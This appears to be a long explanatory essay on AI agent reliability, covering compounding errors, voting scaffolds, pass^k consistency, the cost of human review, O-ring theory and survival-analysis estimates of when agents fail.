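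This study provides weaker evidence about length than the tests on strings, because a longer task may also contain a harder step and the study measures length coarsely. An agent that completes 70% of single tasks would complete 34% of three-task combinations if its errors were independent, so success can drop steeply even when errors do not build on each other. Wang and colleagues used a language model to classify the failures, after checking its labels against a person's on 40 runs. Planning errors and forgotten instructions were prominent. The researchers conclude that better models alone are unlikely to solve the problem, but they tested only one generation of models, which is too few to support that conclusion.

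Newer models have improved on some of these results. Thinking removed self-conditioning in Qwen3, and GPT-5 completed hundreds of times as many additions in one reply as models that answered directly. But GPT-5 still collapsed sharply in Hou and colleagues' letter-replacement test, so better models up to GPT-5 had moved the point of collapse much further out without removing it. Sinha, Hou, Serval, Wang and their colleagues tested no model from the generation of GPT-6 Astra, so the best current models can probably handle longer tasks with fewer errors than these studies found.

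### How well models recover

Most of these experiments measure how often models make mistakes and reveal little about how well they recover. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that their main measure ignores self-correction, which they suggest is a promising way to sustain longer work in tasks where mistakes are easy to undo.

Serval tested recovery by changing the counter in the model's last answer, about 100 steps into the ledger, so that it was too high by 10. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number and never corrected it, although the earlier records were still in its context. The model was arguably only doing its job, because the task required it to continue from the previous value, but an agent that keeps books for months would often be in the same position, with its own earlier entry as the most convenient evidence.

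When Serval placed the correct count before every later message, the model returned to it within two steps in all 20 runs. Irrelevant text alone made the counter fail in 15 of 20 runs of 200 steps, but with the same kind of reminder it failed in none. Neutral text of the same length as the reminder did not help. A single reminder after the first error was much less dependable. Of the 15 runs in which the counter failed, the model never returned to the right number in five, and recovered but later relapsed in four.

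The reminder came from a program that always had the right number. Some real jobs have an equivalent, such as a shop whose scaffold could read the stock level from a database before each decision, so that a mistaken belief about a delivery would last minutes instead of weeks. But no database records whether last month's prices were too high.

Without outside information, models rarely correct themselves. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) tested models on arithmetic procedures and found an average accuracy gap of about 43% between 5-step and 95-step procedures. Models occasionally gave a wrong answer and then a correct one later in the same reply, but counting those replies as correct changed average accuracy by only about 0.03 percentage points. Asking models to check their work does not reliably help either. When Sinha and colleagues told models to verify their running total at every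 turn, the Gemma3 models did better at first but used up their context windows sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved and sometimes made new arithmetic errors during the check.

Self-conditioning may also occur in ordinary agent work. Sinha and colleagues read notes on failed runs in three agent benchmarks and estimate that agents repeating or building on earlier mistakes caused 20%, 33% and 48% of the failures in each, respectively. These figures are rough because the researchers had to judge each failure's cause from written descriptions. Real work gives an agent more help than these arithmetic tests do, since a failed command usually returns an error message. But Wang and colleagues include cases in which the agent missed the message and carried on as if the command had worked.

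### A million steps without an error

If models cannot be relied on to repair their errors later, a scaffold can try to catch each error as it happens. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In an earlier study, leading models solved the puzzle reliably with up to five or six disks, after which their success rate fell to zero.

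Meyerson and colleagues took the idea of splitting a string into pieces to its limit by giving each move to a fresh call of the model. Each call included the overall strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model had to return the next move and the new position. Because the call left out the rest of the history, the model could not get lost in a long text or imitate its earlier mistakes.

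Several calls then voted on each step. The scaffold kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If p is the chance that a single call is right, and all wrong calls give the same wrong answer, which is the worst case, the vote picks the right answer with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If each call is correct 99.9% of the time and an answer needs a three-vote lead to win, the chance of a wrong result is about one in a billion per step, so all million steps succeed about 99.9% of the time. With only one call per step, the task would almost certainly fail. Even if each call were correct only 90% of the time, an eight-vote lead would give a 95% chance of finishing. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks need few extra votes per step. But the compute needed rises exponentially with the number of steps given to each call,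 because longer answers are less likely to match.

The system used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without thinking, and accepted an answer once it led by three votes. It completed all the moves without an error. Errors were not fully independent, since the model made mistakes on a few steps much more often than on others, and one step needed 18 rounds of voting. To limit these correlated errors, the scaffold discarded any answer that was very long or in the wrong format instead of trying to repair it. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones.

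Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting barely helped on their running-total task. One likely reason for the difference is that their model kept its whole history, so every vote started from the same past mistakes, whereas Meyerson and colleagues passed on only the position that won the vote.

Voting can take the place of a check only when answers can be compared and agreement suggests they are right. Each Hanoi move has one right answer in a fixed format, so the scaffold can compare answers exactly, and agreement is good evidence of correctness. If the model is more likely to give a particular wrong answer than the right one, voting makes matters worse. When p, the chance of a right answer, is 40% and the winner needs a lead of three votes, the right answer wins only 23% of the time under the formula. Ten copies of a model asked to price ice cream might agree on a bad price because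 they learned from the same data, or they might give ten slightly different prices, leaving no winner.

When a step has an outside test, such as whether code runs, an agent can retry until it passes, which raises its recovery rate without voting. Many decisions in an ongoing role have neither a single right answer nor a quick test. Meyerson and colleagues also supplied the plan in advance, and they describe how to split up a task well as an open problem. In the Hanoi puzzle, the position of the disks contains everything the next call needs. An agent running a shop has no such complete summary, because nobody knows in April which details of an order will matter when a customer complains in July.

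## How consistent agents are, and how consistent a job needs them to be

An employer who gives an agent the same kind of work every day needs to know how often it will succeed again after succeeding once, which an average success rate does not measure. Suppose two agents each complete 60% of 100 tasks. The variable agent has a 60% chance of completing each task, while the steady agent always completes the same 60 and always fails the other 40. If both attempt every task eight times, the variable agent completes almost every task at least once, but fewer than 2% of them all eight times. The steady agent completes its 60 tasks all eight times and never completes the others.

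Once the employer knows which 60 tasks the steady agent can do, she can give it those and give the rest to people. She can't rely on the variable agent to get any given task right the first time. If she can easily check its results, she can rerun it until one passes, which takes fewer than two attempts on average. If she can't, four in ten of its results will be wrong and she won't know which.

### Measuring repeated success

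The usual measure of this difference comes from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which simulates help desks for a shop and an airline. A language model plays a customer with instructions the agent can't see, such as to return a water bottle and exchange a chair. The agent talks to the customer, looks up and changes records in a database, and must follow a written policy. A program then checks whether the agent gave the customer the required information and left the database in the only correct final state. The simulated customer words its requests differently each time, so repeated runs test whether the agent can handle ordinary variation.

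Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the probability that k independent runs of the same task all succeed, averaged over tasks. Programmers already used pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. As k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls. To estimate pass^k for a task with c successes in n runs, researchers count the groups of k runs that contain only successes and divide by the number of all possible groups:

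pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. If an agent succeeds in six of eight runs, both runs succeed in 15 of the 28 possible pairs, so its pass^2 on that task is 54%.

GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, completed about 61% of the shop tasks in a single run, but its pass^8 was about 25%. Its pass^8 would have been 2% if it had a 61% chance on every task, and 61% if it always passed or always failed a given task. It was therefore between the two agents in the example, with some tasks it could do dependably and many only sometimes.

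Later models have done much better on this kind of work. *GRADUS* (2026) reports that, on a successor to the benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 90% of runs and had a pass^3 of 82%, while GPT-5.2 scored 86% and 76%. These figures aren't directly comparable with GPT-4o's, because the tasks changed and it is easier to succeed in all of three runs than in all of eight.

### How consistent current agents are

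GPT-5 is closer to the steady agent. Of METR's tasks near its time horizon, it always completed about a third, never completed another third, and sometimes completed the rest. If it succeeded half the time on each task in that last group, its pass^4 across all the tasks would be about 35%, compared with 6% for an agent with an even chance on every task. But METR usually runs each task six times, and an agent with a 90% chance of success on a task would pass all six runs 53% of the time. With more runs, GPT-5 would probably have failed some of the tasks it "always" completed.

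The same pattern holds across METR's data. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) examines repeated runs by 26 AI models on 228 tasks. In 83% of model-task pairs, the runs either all succeeded or all failed. If success had depended only on the model and the length of the task, with runs otherwise independent, the figure would have been about 60%. So tasks of equal length must differ a good deal in how hard they are for a given model.

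This directly affects time horizons. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that an October 2026 preprint by Merlet Echavarría estimates the task length at which an agent has an even chance of succeeding in four runs out of four. On average across models, this horizon was 2.33 times shorter than the single-run horizon in METR's first data release and 2.39 times shorter in the second. If tasks of the same length were all equally hard, an agent would need an 84% success rate per run to have an even chance of four successes. With the slope of 0.8 from the earlier example, its horizon at 84% would be eight times shorter than its horizon at 50%. The observed loss is much smaller, and at the recent doubling rate, models would make up a factor of 2.4 in about five months.

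Runs launched together may share a fault or some other test condition, which would make an agent look more consistent than it is. Zhao compared runs from the same batch with runs from different batches and found no clear sign that runs from the same batch agreed more, but the check was too weak to rule out a modest difference.

More recent models come close to the two imaginary agents. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran each of several hundred business workflows 20 times. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra had average success rates of 59% and 58%, but their pass^20 was 25% and 47%. Claude Opus 5 had the best pass^20, at 48%, and never succeeded on 21% of the workflows. At the other extreme, Kimi K3 completed 94% of the workflows at least once but only 18% all 20 times.

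The choice between two leading models can depend on whether the user can check results. On *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of programming in unfamiliar code, GPT-6 Astra earned full marks in all five runs on 15 tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 on 9. But Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks at least once on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for GPT-6 Astra. A stable average score is no evidence of consistency. On the same test, Claude Fable 5.1 varied most from run to run on the same task, yet its overall score barely changed because its good and bad runs cancelled out across tasks.

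On some structured work, the best models are nearly as likely to complete a task five times in a row as they are to complete it once. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tested 19 models on 467 tasks that require long chains of dependent requests to other software. Every model completed between 85% and 92% of the tasks at least once in five attempts, but their pass^5 ranged from 42% to 86%, so the ranking mostly reflected consistency. The leading models' pass^5 was only 2 to 4 percentage points below their single-run rate, while the gap for the small model GPT-5.4 mini was 26 points.

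### Has reliability kept pace with capability?

Researchers increasingly use "capability" for success on a single attempt and "reliability" for consistent success across repeated attempts, as Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, do. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use a broader definition. The group, at Princeton University, includes the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and borrowed its framework from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures kill people. It divides reliability into four dimensions:

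- Consistency is whether repeated runs end the same way, take similar steps and use similar amounts of computing.
- Robustness is whether the agent still succeeds when a tool fails, a data format changes or someone rewords the instructions.
- Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches how often it succeeds.
- Safety is how rarely the agent breaks rules, and how little harm it does when it breaks them.

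Their overall score averages the first three. They report safety separately, because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%.

Rabanser and colleagues measure whether an agent's runs on a task end the same way with (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate on that task. Five successes or five failures in five runs score 1, four successes score 0.36, and three score 0.04. An early version of the paper mistakenly gave every task with mixed results a score of zero. The group corrected this after other researchers noticed, and Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports that the general trend held when the group added newer models.

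The group tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times per task, on 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench and 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark. Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability gains were moderate in customer service and almost absent on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task. Most agents handled failing tools well, but many still had trouble when someone rephrased an instruction.

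These results support the claim that reliability does not automatically rise as fast as accuracy, but they don't show that reliability has stalled. Across the 15 agents, accuracy ranges from 17% to 80% and the reliability score from 0.69 to 0.87. The highest reliability score is 0.13 short of perfect, less than half the lowest score's shortfall of 0.31. An agent that fails steadily can also score well on consistency. The agent with 17% accuracy scored 0.80 for ending the same way each time, almost as high as the 0.83 of the agent at the top of the table. Rabanser and colleagues designed the consistency score this way to separate reliability from ability, but an employer needs both, and pass^k combines them.

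The study also used only one scaffold per benchmark and tested no model from GPT-6 Astra's generation. Its results, together with the leading models' small losses on chained software requests, suggest that consistency has improved faster on structured work than on open-ended work, where more can vary from one run to the next.

### When it pays to check an agent's work

How consistent an agent has to be depends on the cost of its errors. Suppose an agent makes decisions worth v each and gets a share e of them wrong. An error that nobody catches costs L. A reviewer can check each decision at a cost of r and catches a share c of the errors. If a caught error costs nothing beyond the review, the average profit per decision is

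without review: v − e × L

with review: v − r − e × (1 − c) × L

Subtracting the first line from the second shows that review pays when

e × c × L > r

Take a decision worth $5, an uncaught error that costs $1,000, a review that costs $2 and a reviewer who catches 90% of errors.

| Error rate | Profit per decision without review | Profit per decision with review |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −$45.00 | −$2.00 |
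| 1% | −$5.00 | $2.00 |
| 0.3% | $2.00 | $2.70 |
| 0.1% | $4.00 | $2.90 |

Above an error rate of 3%, the employer loses money even with review and should not use the agent. Without review, the agent is profitable only if its error rate is below 0.5%, so an agent that is right 99% of the time loses $5 per decision unless somebody checks it. Review remains the better choice until the error rate falls to about 0.22%, or one error in 450 decisions. Below that, the employer earns more without review.

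These thresholds depend on the cost of an error. If an uncaught error costs $20, review is not worth paying for until the agent is wrong 11% of the time. If it costs $100,000, the agent must be wrong less than once in about 3,300 decisions to make money even with review, and less than once in 45,000 before the employer should drop the review. Rabanser and colleagues also argue that reliability requirements should rise with an agent's autonomy. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be useful to someone who checks its work, but would be unacceptable working on its own. They think this usefulness under supervision helps explain why coding assistants are widely used.

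An employer also has to measure the error rate. If an agent makes n decisions without an error, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Showing that an agent is below the 0.22% threshold would therefore take about 1,350 consecutive error-free decisions, and showing that it is below one in 45,000 would take about 135,000. A perfect record of 20 runs on one workflow is compatible with an error rate of up to 14%. Benchmarks that run each task five or 20 times can rank agents, but they can rarely show that an agent is safe to leave unsupervised when errors are expensive, so that evidence will have to come mostly from records of real work.

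### Errors that nobody can undo

The loss from an error often depends on how long it goes unnoticed. If a wrong stock record costs a shop $30 a day in missed sales, it costs $30 when the manager notices the next morning and $900 when he notices after a month. For reversible errors like this, faster detection reduces L, and a weekly check of the records may do as well as a review of every decision. A review after the fact cannot recover a payment to a fraudster or a deleted database with no backup, so actions like these need a check before the agent takes them.

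Irreversible actions may be a small part of an agent's work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run of 98 actions over 22 minutes in which only two changed anything outside the agent's own workspace. One renamed an account, and the other sent a message to the wrong person. At $2 per review, checking all 98 actions would cost $196, and checking only those two would cost $4. A scaffold can enforce these checks by pausing before any action on a list of risky ones. The reviewer still needs enough context to spot the mistake, since a message to the wrong person can look normal.

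Like the p^n formula, pass^k suits tasks where errors are irreversible. An agent that makes one large payment every working day needs a success rate of about 99.7% to have a 50% chance of getting through a year of 250 payments without a mistake. When errors can be undone quickly, pass^k is too strict, and the average loss per decision is a better guide.

### How good the reviewer has to be

The calculation above assumes a reviewer who catches 90% of errors. If she catches only half of them, at an error rate of 1%, a profit of $2 per decision becomes a loss of $2. The employer breaks even at a catch rate of 70%. A high catch rate is harder to maintain as the agent improves. A reviewer who checks 100 decisions a day from an agent with an error rate of 1% sees about one error a day. At 0.1%, she sees one every two weeks, and people who watch for rare events tend to miss more of them. She may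 also learn that approving everything is nearly always right. If she stops looking, the reported error rate will fall, so an employer might occasionally insert known errors to measure how many she catches.

Reviewing work can also take nearly as long as doing it. A clerk can compare an invoice with an order in a minute, but checking whether a price is sensible may require the same research as setting it. A decision that costs more to review than it is worth cannot be profitable, however careful the reviewer is.

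Review would cost much less if an agent could flag the decisions it was likely to get wrong. Suppose it flagged 10% of its decisions, and these contained 90% of its errors. At an error rate of 1%, reviewing only the flagged decisions would give an average profit of $2.90 per decision, compared with $2 for reviewing everything. Current agents are a long way from this. Rabanser and colleagues measured how well an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. In Princeton's tracker, the 15 agents score between 0.54 and 0.75, and the most accurate agent scores 0.54. Recent models have become better at estimating their overall success rate, but that doesn't help a reviewer choose which decisions to check.

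Another AI model could do the reviewing at a much lower cost. *Into the Unknown* (2026) used models to grade scientific papers written by agents, with four runs per paper. GPT-6 Astra gave the same overall grade in all four runs for 86.5% of the papers, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 57.7%. But a model can grade consistently and still disagree with experts, and GPT-6 Astra was perfectly consistent on the stricter decisions partly because it passed no papers. As with voting, copies of the same model may also make the same mistake. An employer should therefore estimate what share of errors an AI reviewer catches by testing it on work with known errors, as she would for a person.

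### One weak task can spoil the whole product

The errors in a job's many tasks do not always simply add up. In 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart after launch because a rubber seal called an O-ring failed, although thousands of other components worked. The economist Michael Kremer took the accident as the model for *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993). In his theory, a product's expected value is proportional to the probabilities that each worker does their task correctly, multiplied together. If one probability is near zero, so is the expected value, however skilled the other workers are.

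Suppose a product takes 20 tasks to make and is worthless if any of them goes wrong. An agent that does each task correctly 95% of the time makes a good product in 36% of attempts. A second agent has the same average, but it is right 99% of the time on 19 tasks and 20% of the time on the last. It makes a good product in only 17% of attempts. If a person who is right 99% of the time takes over the weak task, the second agent's success rate rises to 82%. Giving that person one of the first agent's tasks would raise its rate only from 36% to 37%. An agent with a known weakness can therefore be worth more to a firm than one that is fairly good at everything, provided the firm has someone who can do the weak task.

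Kremer's theory also implies that an unreliable worker does the most damage when everything else goes well. If each of the other 19 tasks succeeds 99% of the time, replacing a 99% worker with a 90% agent on the remaining task lowers the chance of a good product by 7 percentage points. If each of the other 19 succeeds 90% of the time, the same replacement lowers it by about 1 point. So the firms with the most careful staff have the strongest reason to keep an unreliable agent away from unchecked work, even if it costs almost nothing to run.

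The O-ring multiplication applies in full to tasks whose failure ruins everything else and goes unnoticed until then. An unpaid rent bill can close a shop, but a dull product description only loses it a few sales. Inspection also weakens the effect, because a firm that finds a bad seal before assembly loses only the seal.

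## Whether failure becomes more or less likely as work goes on

An owner who leaves an agent in charge of a shop for a year wants to know when it is likely to fail, as well as how likely. If most failures come in the first week, she can watch it closely for that week and then relax, but if the risk grows every month, a first month without failures should not reassure her. Success rates and pass^k cannot distinguish these cases because they don't record when failures happen. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that medical researchers use to study how long patients live, is designed to analyze the timing of such events.

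### Runs that have not failed yet

Suppose a researcher starts five year-long runs of a simulated shop. Three agents fail, on days 40, 90 and 200, and two are still working properly on day 365, when the simulation stops. The three failures came after 110 days on average, but that figure leaves out the two best runs. Treating those two as failures on day 365 gives an average of 212 days, which is also too low, because they had not failed by then. A run is called censored if it ends before the agent fails, since the researcher knows only that the time to failure is longer than the run.

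The usual solution is the Kaplan-Meier estimate of the survival curve, the share of runs that last beyond each point in time without failing. Whenever a run fails, the researcher multiplies the previous estimate by the share of runs then under way that did not fail at that time.

| Day | Runs under way | Failures | Share that got past the day | Estimated survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 0.8 |
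| 90 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 0.6 |
| 200 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.4 |

The estimate then stays at 0.4 until day 365, and survival after that is unknown. The estimate is also very imprecise because there are only five runs. A standard 95% interval for survival at the end of the year is about 5% to 75%.

The method also handles runs that end before the agent fails. *KoMbine* (2025), a paper on Kaplan-Meier curves in medicine, explains that a patient who leaves a study counts as at risk until that moment and then drops out of the calculation. If the researcher had switched off one of the two good runs on day 150 to save money, only two runs would have been under way on day 200, and survival would have fallen from 0.6 to 0.3. The method works only if the reason for stopping is unrelated to an approaching failure. A researcher who switches off agents when they start to behave oddly, and records those runs as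 censored rather than failed, will make the agents look more durable than they are.

### Why the direction matters

The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next moment, given no failure so far. The p^n formula for errors assumes that this rate is constant. If it is, an agent has a half-life, like a radioactive atom, and one that has worked for 300 days is as likely to fail the next day as a new one. The five runs above had three failures in 1,060 days, so a constant hazard rate would be about 0.28% per day and the half-life about 245 days.

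The simplest curve that lets the hazard change is the Weibull curve:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

Here S(t) is the chance of surviving to time t, λ sets the timescale, and k is the shape parameter, unrelated to the count k in pass^k. If k is 1, the hazard is constant. If k is below 1, the hazard falls, as it does for a product whose defects show up early. If k is above 1, the hazard rises, as it does for a car part that wears out.

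Whether an owner should restart her agent periodically depends on whether its hazard rises or falls over time. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of lasting 100 days, and she can replace it on day 50 with a fresh copy that takes over without losing anything. With a constant hazard, the replacement makes no difference. With a rising hazard (a shape of 2), it raises the chance of lasting 100 days to 71%. With a falling hazard (a shape of 0.6), it lowers the chance to 40%, because the original agent was already past the period when it was most likely to fail.

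### The half-life and its withdrawal

The debate about AI agents began with METR's time horizons. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, treated METR's success curves as survival curves, measuring time by how long a person needs for the task. He found that a constant chance of failure per minute of that time fitted the results about as well overall as METR's formula, with one parameter for each agent instead of two. On this model, the 50% time horizon is the agent's half-life. An agent with a half-life of one hour completes half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks.

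The p^n formula offers a natural explanation for a constant hazard, with the subtasks of a long task as its steps. If this explanation is right, agents seldom recover from earlier mistakes. Ord compared the constant-hazard model with METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. The ratio of the two horizons is 0.25, while the model predicts 0.32, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

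People did better on long tasks than a constant hazard, meaning a fixed chance of failure per minute, would predict. They succeeded on about half of tasks lasting an hour and a half, which implies about 6% success on 12-hour tasks, but their actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting their mistakes. He also offered a more mundane explanation, that METR's human curve mixes people of different ability. He warned that a similar effect could distort the AI curves, since some tasks may be easier per minute than others.

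In January 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's data and got a shape below 1 for every model. Ord accepted the result the following month in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and gave up his assumption of a constant hazard rate. The shapes for AI agents clustered around 0.6 and had changed little as models improved, while the shape for people was about 0.37. If this is right, a person with the same 50% horizon as an agent does better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones. Claude Opus 4.5 puzzled Ord. Its 50% horizon was excellent and its 80% horizon only average, so he had expected its shape to be closer to the human one, but it was not.

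### How easy and hard tasks imitate a falling hazard

No one in this debate had measured how likely an agent is to fail in the second hour of a ten-hour task once it has got through the first. Each point on a horizon curve comes from a different set of tasks, so the problem in Ord's footnote could still apply.

Suppose half the tasks of every length are easy for an agent, with a 2% risk of failure each hour, and half are hard, with a 50% risk each hour. Neither risk changes as the work goes on. The table shows what a researcher would see if they could not tell the two kinds apart.

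| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Overall success | Apparent risk in the last hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 98% | 50% | 74% | 26% |
| 2 hours | 96% | 25% | 61% | 18% |
| 3 hours | 94% | 13% | 53% | 12% |
| 4 hours | 92% | 6% | 49% | 8% |
| 5 hours | 90% | 3% | 47% | 5% |

The apparent risk falls from 26% to 5% even though no task becomes safer. Success on the hard tasks quickly approaches zero, so beyond a few hours the easy tasks account for nearly all the remaining successes and therefore nearly all of the further decline.

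Zhao proves this for a model in which every task has a hazard with the same Weibull shape, multiplied by a number representing how difficult that task is for the agent. Mixing tasks of different difficulty flattens the overall curve, so the shape fitted to the whole set is never higher than the shape within each task. Zhao also shows that every within-task shape from the fitted value upwards can produce exactly the same curve, given a suitable spread of difficulty. A fitted shape of 0.6 is therefore compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises within each task, and more data of the same kind would not distinguish between these. When Zhao simulated tasks with a constant hazard and varying difficulty, a Weibull fit gave a shape of 0.53, lower than the figure that changed Ord's mind.

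The same holds for METR's formula when its slope is 1 or less, that is, when the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. When the slope is above 1, the curve does rule out a constant or falling hazard within Zhao's model. The human figure of 0.37 is open to the same objection as the AI figures, so it is not good evidence that people become less likely to fail as a task goes on.

### What repeated runs add

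Repeated runs of the same task contain information that a single curve lacks. With a constant hazard, two runs of a one-hour task expose the agent to as much risk as one run of a two-hour task of the same difficulty. If the hazard falls, the second hour of a long run is safer than another first hour, so the single task has to be longer than two hours to be equally risky. If the hazard rises, a task shorter than two hours is enough. In Zhao's model the equivalent task is longer by a factor of

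2^(1/k)

The factor 2^(1/k) is 2 when k is 1, 4 when k is 0.5, and about 1.4 when k is 2. Zhao solved for k by comparing how often pairs of runs both succeeded with how often single runs succeeded on longer tasks.

METR's agents tend to either pass a given task every time or fail it every time (the 83% agreement that Nguyen and Fithian found), so succeeding twice is not much harder than succeeding once. This raises the estimate of k above 1. For the five leading models in METR's first data release, which include o3 and GPT-5, Zhao's estimates of k run from about 2.2 to 4.1. All five intervals exclude a constant hazard, even when Zhao used only pairs of runs from different batches. In the main analyses of both releases, no model had an interval that clearly indicated a falling hazard.

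The second release gives a weaker result. In the main analysis, the intervals for nine of ten leading models exclude a constant hazard, but none do when Zhao keeps only the tasks that people completed under timed conditions. The finding depends partly on how researchers guessed the lengths of the other tasks. It also assumes that runs of a task are independent, that the spread of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks, and that METR's formula describes the overall curve. The independence assumption is the most worrying, because hidden links between runs would make the hazard seem to rise.

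Even if all of that holds, the calculation also assumes that a two-hour task is a one-hour task that continues for another hour, and METR never ran the same task at two lengths. Without that assumption, a shape parameter (k) above 1 may mean only that difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a person needs, not that agents wear down. If each task were either within an agent's ability or beyond it, and the agent always got the same result, the formula would give an infinitely large k even though nothing had changed over time. Repeated runs agree often enough that differences in task difficulty seem at least as likely an explanation as deterioration. Zhao leaves open which is right.

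Zhao discloses that AI assistants did much of the derivation and coding, and reports personally checking the results. Readers need to take little of the proof on trust, because it follows from standard results and anybody can reproduce its logic with a table like the one above. The estimates from repeated runs are more complicated and would benefit from an independent check.

Nguyen and Fithian give another reason to doubt that the time a task takes humans can be treated as time during which an agent might fail. METR assumed that difficulty rises evenly with each doubling of human time, but Nguyen and Fithian's flexible curve predicted held-out results better. On this curve, difficulty for AI was nearly flat for tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes. It is much more plausible that METR's tasks in that range are about equally hard than that agents run almost no risk of failing between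 the second minute and the thirtieth and then become vulnerable again. A rise in the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore a smaller advance than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

### Extrapolating to 99%

The choice of curve makes a large difference at high success rates but little near 50%. The table compares three curves that researchers have fitted to METR's data, each for an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours.

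| Assumed curve | 80% horizon | 90% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on 160-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 5.2 hours | 2.4 hours | 14 minutes | 0.1% |
| METR's formula, slope 0.8 | 2.8 hours | 1 hour | 3 minutes | 14% |
| Weibull, shape 0.6 | 2.4 hours | 42 minutes | 50 seconds | 6% |

At 80% the curves differ by a factor of about two, and at 99% by a factor of 17. If the time horizon doubles every four months and the curve keeps its shape, this agent's successors would reach 16 hours at 99% after about two years on the first curve, two years and nine months on the second, and three years and five months on the third. The fit to existing results does not settle which curve to use. On task families that METR left out of the fitting, the Weibull did about as well as METR's standard formula. Ord mildly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before seeing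 the data, and he concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain". His estimate of the gap between the two curves, a factor of 20, is larger than this table's because the gap depends on the fitted slopes.

Researchers disagree even about the 80% horizon. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted a model in which tasks of equal length vary in difficulty, and distinguished two meanings of the term. The first is the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time on a task of average difficulty. The second is the length at which it succeeds on 80% of attempts at a randomly chosen task, which is what an employer assigning mixed work would care about. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss estimated the first at about 21 minutes and the second at less than one minute, while METR's figure was 15 minutes.

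In the comments, Thomas Kwa of METR replied that METR's curve pools all tasks of a similar length, including hard ones, so it is already closer to the second meaning. Moss conceded that it was a mistake to say METR measured the first. Alex Barry, a statistician who works with METR, had built a similar model whose 80% horizons were about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that Moss's horizons were so low because his model counted errors in the guessed task lengths as real differences in difficulty. Moss's second measure is typically about a tenth of METR's figure, so his and Barry's estimates from the same data differ by a factor of roughly 20, even at an 80% success rate, which is far below what many employers need.

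A very high success rate may also measure something other than ability. METR capped one of its alternative curves at 99.5%, based on research suggesting that people fail between one in 200 and one in 100 trivial tasks. A person's 99% horizon might therefore be very short too, yet people hold jobs for years because they or their colleagues notice most slips. It makes sense for an employer who needs 99% reliability to test the agent on her own short tasks instead of relying on a fitted curve, since a few hundred runs of a three-minute task cost little.

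### Human minutes and days of operation

All these curves measure the hazard per minute of task difficulty, where difficulty is the time a human would need for the task. The shop owner needs the hazard per day of operation, and no formula converts one into the other. An agent with a 50% time horizon of 16 hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a human 16 hours, which does not imply that it has an even chance of breaking down by its sixteenth hour of work.

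The risk of failure per minute also depends on the kind of work. METR (2026) notes that time horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and research tasks, partly because of poor perception. If the hazard is constant, the failure rate per minute is therefore 40 to 100 times as high for clicking through web pages as for programming. A shop manager's day includes some of both.

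Agents can also fail while doing no work. *ReLiveGym* (2026) runs agents over weeks of replayed events. In one run, an agent based on a Claude Haiku model had to write a daily digest and could choose when to sleep. It worked normally for a week, slept for three weeks, and then tried to deliver the missing digests on the last day. By the calendar, the agent failed on day 8, but it did almost no human-minutes of work between the first week and the last day.

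As time passes, an agent faces changes that a longer task alone wouldn't bring. Its memory fills with summaries of summaries, cash runs down, suppliers change their terms, and an old mistake may begin to have consequences. A restart would undo the changes in the agent but not those in its surroundings.

### Time to failure in running agents

According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), few studies have directly measured when deployed agents fail, and most of the evidence comes from short artificial tasks or from simulations with a handful of runs.

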